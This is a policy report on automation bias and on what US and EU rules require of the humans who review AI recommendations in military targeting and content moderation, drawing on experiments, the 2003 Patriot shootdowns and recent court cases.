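The civilians came from a larger experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people overconfident in a system whose limits they don't yet understand.

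These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The task had two possible answers, and participants got barely half of the practice rounds right, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Neither experiment could test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

### What makes people check less

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice when the task was harder. Time pressure may explain some of this, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

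People are also more likely to follow advice when told that the adviser is reliable. Half of the recommendations came with a statement that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training", and the other half with one that testing was still under way. The first statement made the general public slightly more likely to follow the AI, by 1.7 points, and made cadets nearly twice as likely to follow the advice, whether it came from an AI or a person. The statement had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, although it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more. An army that gives its analysts an inflated accuracy figure could mislead the most conscientious of them in the same way.

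An accurate machine causes a different problem, because its errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters given better AI assessed résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters given deliberately imperfect AI. It also describes a test in which radiologists read mammograms with advice they thought came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

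The effect of workload is harder to measure. Drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on American air defence, Hawley points out in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Long uneventful periods wear down their attention. A moderator with a quota, by contrast, has too much to do.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

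The Patriot missile system, which Hawley worked on, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for an operator to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence summarised the Royal Air Force inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with more emphasis on recognising generic threats than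 on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Several other things had already gone wrong. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and so were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

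The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked information, time and practice in spotting false alarms. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. Even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence to contradict a symbol showing a missile heading towards them.

After this, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. On 2 April a Patriot nonetheless destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, and accounts of why differ. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

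The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. One battery had mistaken the jet for a missile and told the centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery. Each report made the crews elsewhere more confident in the mistaken identification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is one shootdown for every 20,500 friendly sorties, so most operators would never have seen such an error. But the shootdowns were also 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. A crew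 could have been right to think that the system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and still have had good reason to doubt it whenever it identified a target.

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them. He recalls a general asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

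The same trust in the system also had benefits. Patriot units stopped at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles, and probably the ninth. A crew that second-guessed every alert might have let one through.

### How many errors remain after review

Some simple arithmetic shows how these two kinds of mistake combine. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 40 per cent of its errors but override 2 per cent of its correct outputs, 7.8 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If they catch only 5 per cent of the errors and override nothing else, 9.5 per cent are wrong. These inputs are illustrative, since no army or platform has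 published the real ones. The table applies them to 1,000 recommendations and adds a more accurate machine.

| Machine error | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors that get through | Correct outputs lost | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 26 |

In the last row, review increases the total number of errors, because the machine alone would have made ten. With these catch and override rates, a reviewer adds more errors than they remove when the machine's error rate is below about 4.8 per cent.

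The total counts all errors equally, but they aren't equal in a strike. If the outputs are proposed targets, the more careful reviewers in the second row prevent 35 more wrong strikes than those in the first and drop 18 valid targets. An army that takes civilian lives seriously should accept that trade-off, and probably also the one in the last row, where review prevents four wrong strikes but drops about 20 valid targets. A platform can treat the two kinds of error more equally because it can usually reverse either.

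Reviewers in at least one experiment were much worse than those in the table at telling a machine's correct outputs from its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. If reviewers rejected 23 per cent of the correct outputs of a machine that is right nine times in ten, 20.7 per cent of all decisions would be wrong, even if they caught all its errors. The AI in the experiment was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in this comparison, and people would presumably reject fewer correct outputs from a more accurate one.

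*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The latter result is to be expected, because a reviewer who knows less than the machine will often override it wrongly.

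*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger update by the same team, finds it again, at −0.35. The update includes 1,955 comparisons with people working alone but only 171 that also tested the AI alone, and results vary widely between experiments. These averages do not show that armies should remove the reviewer, because the experiments measure accuracy without accounting for the difference in harm between killing a civilian and missing a radar.

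Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that because human oversight doesn't reliably prevent harm, requiring it gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them adopt flawed algorithms they would otherwise have to defend. He accepts that oversight might be a reasonable compromise if any of the proposed forms worked.

Some forms of human review seem to work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking applications for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other side doesn't respond. The AI gave a separate recommendation on each legal requirement. Reviewers caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some, and they generally did better with the AI than either reviewers or the AI did alone. Going through a file one requirement at a time probably helped, because each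 recommendation gave reviewers something specific to check.

### Remedies

One common proposal is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, yet when the advice was wrong, the civilians still changed their answers for the worse 18 per cent of the time. Judging first may have helped, but the experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on computer-security alerts, cites earlier research in which delaying the recommendation reduced over-reliance but could make experienced analysts ignore good advice. Reviewers must also be able to judge the case unaided, which an analyst can do with a photograph but hardly with a man whom software has picked out from millions of phone records.

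Hiding the machine's verdict altogether has better support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When they saw its verdict, they relied on it too much, and their overall accuracy did not improve. When they saw only the evidence it had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on claims where the verdict was right, and did not change significantly on claims where it was wrong. The test covered only claims on which the AI had low confidence, but platforms send people much the same kind of case, so the result is relevant to moderation.

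*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a related design, "evaluative" AI, on people reporting illegal content under EU law. This design helps people weigh the possible answers instead of just recommending one. When the AI was wrong, participants using this design chose the right legal category more often, but the reasons they wrote were no better. The participants were users, not professional moderators.

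Explanations have done less well. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people saw analyses written by a language model alongside another model's predictions about income and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions. Reviewers who read a well-written argument for a recommendation still haven't checked it against other evidence.

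Training looks more promising, though its effect is hard to separate from differences in who receives it. West Point both selects its cadets and teaches them about AI, and either could explain their results. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. In this randomised experiment, 32 analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated, and they did better with training. But recognising a fake image is a different skill from noticing that a machine's recommendation is wrong.

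An organisation can also plant known errors among the real cases to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. The Army did something similar after 2003, adding incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports no measured effect and says similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. A platform could plant test posts in the ordinary queue, as long as reviewers' decisions about them don't affect users. An army would have to keep fake targets well away from real weapons, so it would be safer to use them in exercises.

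A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first misses. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 40 per cent of errors, each wrongly override 2 per cent of correct outputs, and can each veto a target. If they judge independently, together they catch 64 per cent of errors. Of 1,000 proposed targets, 100 of them wrong, 36 wrong targets get through instead of the 60 that a single reviewer would miss, but the number of valid targets wrongly rejected doubles to about 36. At Karbala the extra opinions made things worse, because each post treated the others' reports as confirmation.

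Slowing down would probably have saved the Tornado, but the experiments above don't isolate the effect of extra time. Delay can also prevent a unit from intercepting a real missile. After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Most target lists don't have this problem, because a building that software nominates will usually still be there the next day.

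### From the experiment to the job

The aircraft experiments are probably too optimistic about target lists. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide and find the right answer, but a profile built from phone records offers no such check. About half of the advice was wrong, so participants had more reason to stay alert than an analyst whose software is usually right. Lavender's reported 20 seconds per target is longer than the seven or ten seconds in the experiment, but the analyst has to judge whether a man is a fighter, not what shape a wing is. (Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds were probably incorrect.)

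However, professionals have more experience than cadets, and more depends on their answers. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. They also point out that an organisation can order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot crews, for example, had largely done what the Army taught them to do. Errors that result from such orders would look like automation bias, but training the operators wouldn't prevent them.

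Content moderation is closer to laboratory conditions, since moderators also make many short decisions on a screen. So the fact-checking result may carry over fairly well. But a rater in an experiment doesn't spend months reviewing violent videos, and usually has no auditor whose answer they are trying to predict.

A platform could measure with little effort how seeing a classifier's verdict affects its reviewers' decisions. It could hide the verdict from a random half of the reviewers, then have a panel with plenty of time judge a sample of both groups' decisions. An armed force would have to run the same test on old cases or in exercises, because it can't let a wrong strike go ahead for the sake of a test.

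## What the rules require of the human

The main American and European rules don't require armies or platforms to run a test like that. They tend to use phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an inspector would have to interpret before deciding whether anyone had complied. A rule that names an act, such as a signature by a particular official before a weapon enters service, is much easier to enforce. The rules on strikes and moderation do name some acts, but most of these concern a system's design or paperwork, and few concern what a person does with a single target or post.

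### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This duty falls mainly on the people who design and buy the weapon. The weapon can comply even if the officer using it exercises no judgement, as long as the design makes judgement possible. Officers must also use it "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, a requirement that is no easier to check than the first.

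The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike either. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", and it allows the armed forces to field such weapons after a review. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official's claim that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The claim is wrong if being in the loop means authorising each strike, and true only in the loose sense that somebody switched the weapon on.

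The rules for approving the weapons themselves are more exact. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. An inspector could ask to see these approvals, or the certificates showing that operators have completed their training. Engineers can also test whether the weapon meets the requirement to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator.

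Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The largest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has locked on to is semi-autonomous. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone sent to a grid square to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there would therefore count as autonomous.

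Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on its crew's behaviour. A missile that finds its target after launch qualifies if its crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its sensor switches on. An inspector therefore could not classify the missile by examining the hardware alone. Just Security points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy of this kind.

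The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. Maven proposes targets but doesn't fire at them, so the software that recommended the school in Minab apparently needed no senior review. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, considers the use of AI in target development a gap in regulation. The gap is serious because an approver can meet every requirement for the missile and still know nothing about how the target got on the target list.

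A 2021 Pentagon memo does apply to such software, though it isn't binding in the way a department instruction is. It set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. But the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

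### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried the article. A new chapter describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

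These passages are forecasts and don't exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". But neither the forecasts nor the warnings specify what an officer should do before accepting a proposed target. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

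Senior officials had been preparing for this change for years. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Yet in 2026 the Pentagon says publicly that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and the Pentagon itself decides which decisions are critical.

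In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The memorandum doesn't specify how much judgement people should exercise. It requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and "take corrective action as needed". People can correct the output of software that summarises reports, but they can't correct the outcome of a missile that has already landed.

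The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. A framework issued with the 2024 memorandum contained one of the few explicit American requirements for a human in the loop. It barred agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That prohibition has apparently lapsed, unless another nuclear policy or the new memorandum's classified annex preserves it.

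Senator Ruben Gallego worried that 90 days was too short, and asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and target-recommending software from causing friendly-fire incidents (Gallego, 2026). He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that other countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. The deadline passed in early September. As of late November 2026, no updated directive appeared to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the policy requires.

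### The Senate's version

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. They repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but add checkable requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous systems would need a way to stop an attack and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each selected target. A central repository would record failures and near misses.

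These additions would make it easier to establish what the machine did. The required records would cover how the system selected a target, but apparently not how long the operator looked at the target or how often operators rejected targets. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what human judgement should involve when staff use AI to plan an attack. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational-testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

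The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in mid-2026, and the House would have to agree to the same text before it could become law.

### The law of war, Britain and the UN talks

The law of war requires the people who plan and order strikes to observe distinction, proportionality and precaution. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

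An investigator can check afterwards whether someone verified a target, for example whether they opened a recent picture of the building. It is harder to assess whether verification was "feasible", because that depends on the time, equipment and information available. An army could argue that it could not feasibly look closely at 1,000 targets in a few days, and a critic could reply that the army chose both the number of targets and the date.

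Article 57 also requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. That requirement helps very little once a drone has lost its radio link, so the person who launches the drone or locks on to the target has to anticipate what might change during the remaining flight.

British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence, which published this wording in 2022, accepts that involvement can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy requires people to be involved, whereas the American directive requires only a design that allows judgement. But the British wording covers both an officer who draws a box on a map and one who studies each vehicle. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous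 weapons, but the government declined. It is reportedly reviewing the policy.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. A 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included more concrete measures, such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. An inspector could check a weapon's settings against those limits. But the consensus rule lets a single state block a text, and states have not agreed to the ban that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for.

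### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first developer of the most advanced models to put them on classified government networks, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

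When Anthropic refused, the government banned its products from military work and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure of what they can rely on. That worry is reasonable for an officer whose software might refuse a task during an operation, but it doesn't explain why the government had to blacklist the company when it could have bought from another one.

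The weapons limit ruled out only fully autonomous weapons. It would have allowed Claude to rank targets for a person to approve, as unnamed sources say Claude did in Maven, and it set no standard for that approval.

The company would also have struggled to find out how the military used its model on classified networks. Training the model to refuse certain tasks avoids this problem because the restriction works without outside monitoring. But this training became the main issue in one of the two court cases.

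The cases concern different statutes. In California, a judge set aside one designation on 27 August 2026 because the statute it was made under covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

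On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

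Seventeen former national security officials think this gives developers a reason not to build safeguards. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also argue that the Pentagon announced its decision before it supplied its reasons. Hegseth issued the formal determination four days after the public announcement.

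On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until then, the second designation stands. Neither court had to decide whether a person must approve a strike.

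The June memorandum is meant to prevent other suppliers from doing the same. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Even without the memorandum, putting such a limit in a contract would be weak protection, because a contract binds only one supplier and the Pentagon had replaced Claude within months.

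### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act specifies procedure in much more detail than the military rules do. Each article below sets a requirement that a regulator could check.

| Article | Operative words | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Terms must cover "algorithmic decision-making and human review" | Whether the published terms describe both |
| 15 | Reports must give "the possible rate of error" of automated tools | Whether the report contains the figures |
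| 17 | Users must get "information on the use made of automated means" | Whether the notice to the user contains it |
| 20 | Appeal decisions may not be taken "solely on the basis of automated means" | Whether a member of staff took part |
| 42 | The largest platforms must report moderation staff by official EU language | Whether the numbers are there |

Article 17 requires a platform to send a *statement of reasons* to a user whose post or account it restricts. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and the law or rule that the post broke. Platforms don't have to send one for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so the requirement doesn't cover much of the spam that software deletes.

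None of these articles requires a person to make the first decision. A platform can let software remove a post within a second of upload, as long as it tells the user how it used automation. The law mainly requires human involvement at the appeal, under Article 20, which doesn't apply to small companies.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". This could mean that a qualified person reads each appeal, or that one person watches a dashboard while software proposes hundreds of decisions and a colleague clicks to confirm them. The Act's introductory recitals support the stricter reading, because they describe appeals as "subject to human review where automated means are used", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties. Article 20 requires the staff to be qualified but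 sets no minimum for the time they spend on an appeal or the context they see.

### When a score counts as the decision

EU data-protection law goes further for some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

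Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities issued in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "confirm". Human oversight must be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture", and the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover authority, skill and information, but not time, which this report also treats as a condition for human judgement.

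In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

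Under this reasoning, a user could argue that a classifier made a moderation decision if reviewers almost always accept its output. The user would still have to show that the decision significantly affected them, which is hard for one deleted comment but easier for a closed account that provided their income. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken Article 22 when its software limited the visibility of an account that its owner used professionally. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court examined what Uber's human reviewers did in a case about drivers who had lost access to their accounts, and found the reviewers' involvement little more than symbolic.

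The officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would probably struggle to meet the same test, but EU data-protection law doesn't cover military operations. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 of the Act will require that people can oversee high-risk AI effectively and are aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is easier to check than most human-review rules, but it wouldn't apply to an army using the same software to choose whom to kill. Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either.

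### The American position on moderation

American federal law does not generally require platforms to have a person review removals or appeals. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material they consider objectionable, and it does not distinguish between actions taken by people and by software. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but software can do this alone. The short deadline may encourage platforms to automate.

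Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that would make large platforms explain removals, and the Texas law would also make them hear appeals. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to lower courts, and indicated that the Constitution generally protects a platform's choices about which posts to display in its main feeds. A federal rule requiring a person to decide every appeal could face a similar challenge. American users therefore depend mostly on what platforms promise in their terms.

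### Flexible or specific wording

Air defence is the best argument for flexible wording. A rule that required a person to approve each shot would make a gun system useless against a volley of rockets, leaving the people below unprotected. A planned strike on a building allows hours of checking, so a single rule that suited both cases would have to be very weak. Another argument is that technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy can be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies, said the directive's drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology.

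People can also comply with specific rules without exercising judgement. If an army required analysts to spend a minute on each target, an analyst could wait out the minute without opening the file. Holder criticised the Uruzgan crew for being preoccupied with meeting the criteria for a strike, which suggests a similar danger.

The wording is so flexible that almost any conduct satisfies it. A commander can decide that twenty seconds allows an "appropriate" level of judgement, and nobody has to explain why it was enough. DiNapoli has a similar objection to "in the loop" language, which he thinks encourages officials to insert a human somewhere and consider the problem solved. He would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control, applied from development to use, though that wording would be flexible too. Horowitz is less worried about changes to the directive because he trusts the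 military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to require by law a human role in decisions about force.

Air defence shows why requirements should differ between weapons, but the requirement for each weapon should still be written down. The officials who approve a system could state what its operator must examine, how much time the operator will normally have, and how the operator can refuse. For a gun that shoots down rockets, they might specify a few seconds and a switch that stops the firing. For software that lists suspected fighters, they might specify the original intelligence on each name and enough time to read it. The Pentagon's senior review already requires officials to verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgement, so they could record what they took "appropriate" to mean. Extending this practice to target lists would require a new rule, because Maven and similar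 systems apparently fall outside that review.

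## Why outsiders cannot tell how much a person decided

Even if officials wrote down what an operator must examine before each approval, a judge or journalist would still need a way to tell whether the operator had examined it. They have mostly official assurances for strikes and, for posts, labels that the platforms choose themselves.

### What the labels leave out

Hegseth assured senators that people make the decisions, but that does not establish how much of each case they examine. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked him more specifically whether people reviewed the output of AI in the Iran campaign, at what point they did so, and whether anybody had verified the school in Minab as a target (quoted in Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). The timing matters because a person who checks a raw detection sees different evidence from one who checks a finished target file.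 Soon after the strike, the Pentagon refused to say whether an AI system had suggested it, according to Futurism. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Platforms have to be more specific, at least in the EU, where they send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. One field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The Commission's guidance doesn't define the "decision process" that the second label describes. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) suggests this is partly why platforms apply the label differently.

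Suppose an uploaded picture matches the fingerprint of one that a moderator banned last year. The platform could label its removal "fully automated" because nobody looks at the new copy, or "partially automated" because a person once judged the picture. If a classifier flags a post and a moderator removes it with one click, the platform could choose "partially automated" or "not automated". Each label would be defensible, but none would show how long the moderator looked.

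### The database against the platforms' own reports

Researchers have compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports since it opened in September 2023. In the database's first 100 days, X sent about 466,000 entries but reported more than 2 million moderation actions for the same period, according to Papaevangelou and Votta's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025). Their own study covered 439 million entries from eight platforms over four months. X labelled all its decisions as manual, although its reports described automated moderation, and dated them to the day it detected the content.

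TikTok labelled most of its decisions as automated, yet it reported 5,827 moderators in 2023. X reported 2,496, although the entries, taken literally, would make it the most human-moderated large platform in the EU. Platforms count moderators differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a platform with a high automated share can still have a large human staff.

Trujillo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 630 million entries from the second half of 2025. By then the European Commission had matched the categories in the reports to those in the database, partly, it said, so that outsiders could look for mismatches. The researchers found many. Besides the doubtful automation labels from X and Meta described earlier, the number of actions in the reports differed from the number in the database for several platforms. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own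 initiative under their own rules, where the two counts should agree.

| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the platform's report (millions) | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
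| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |

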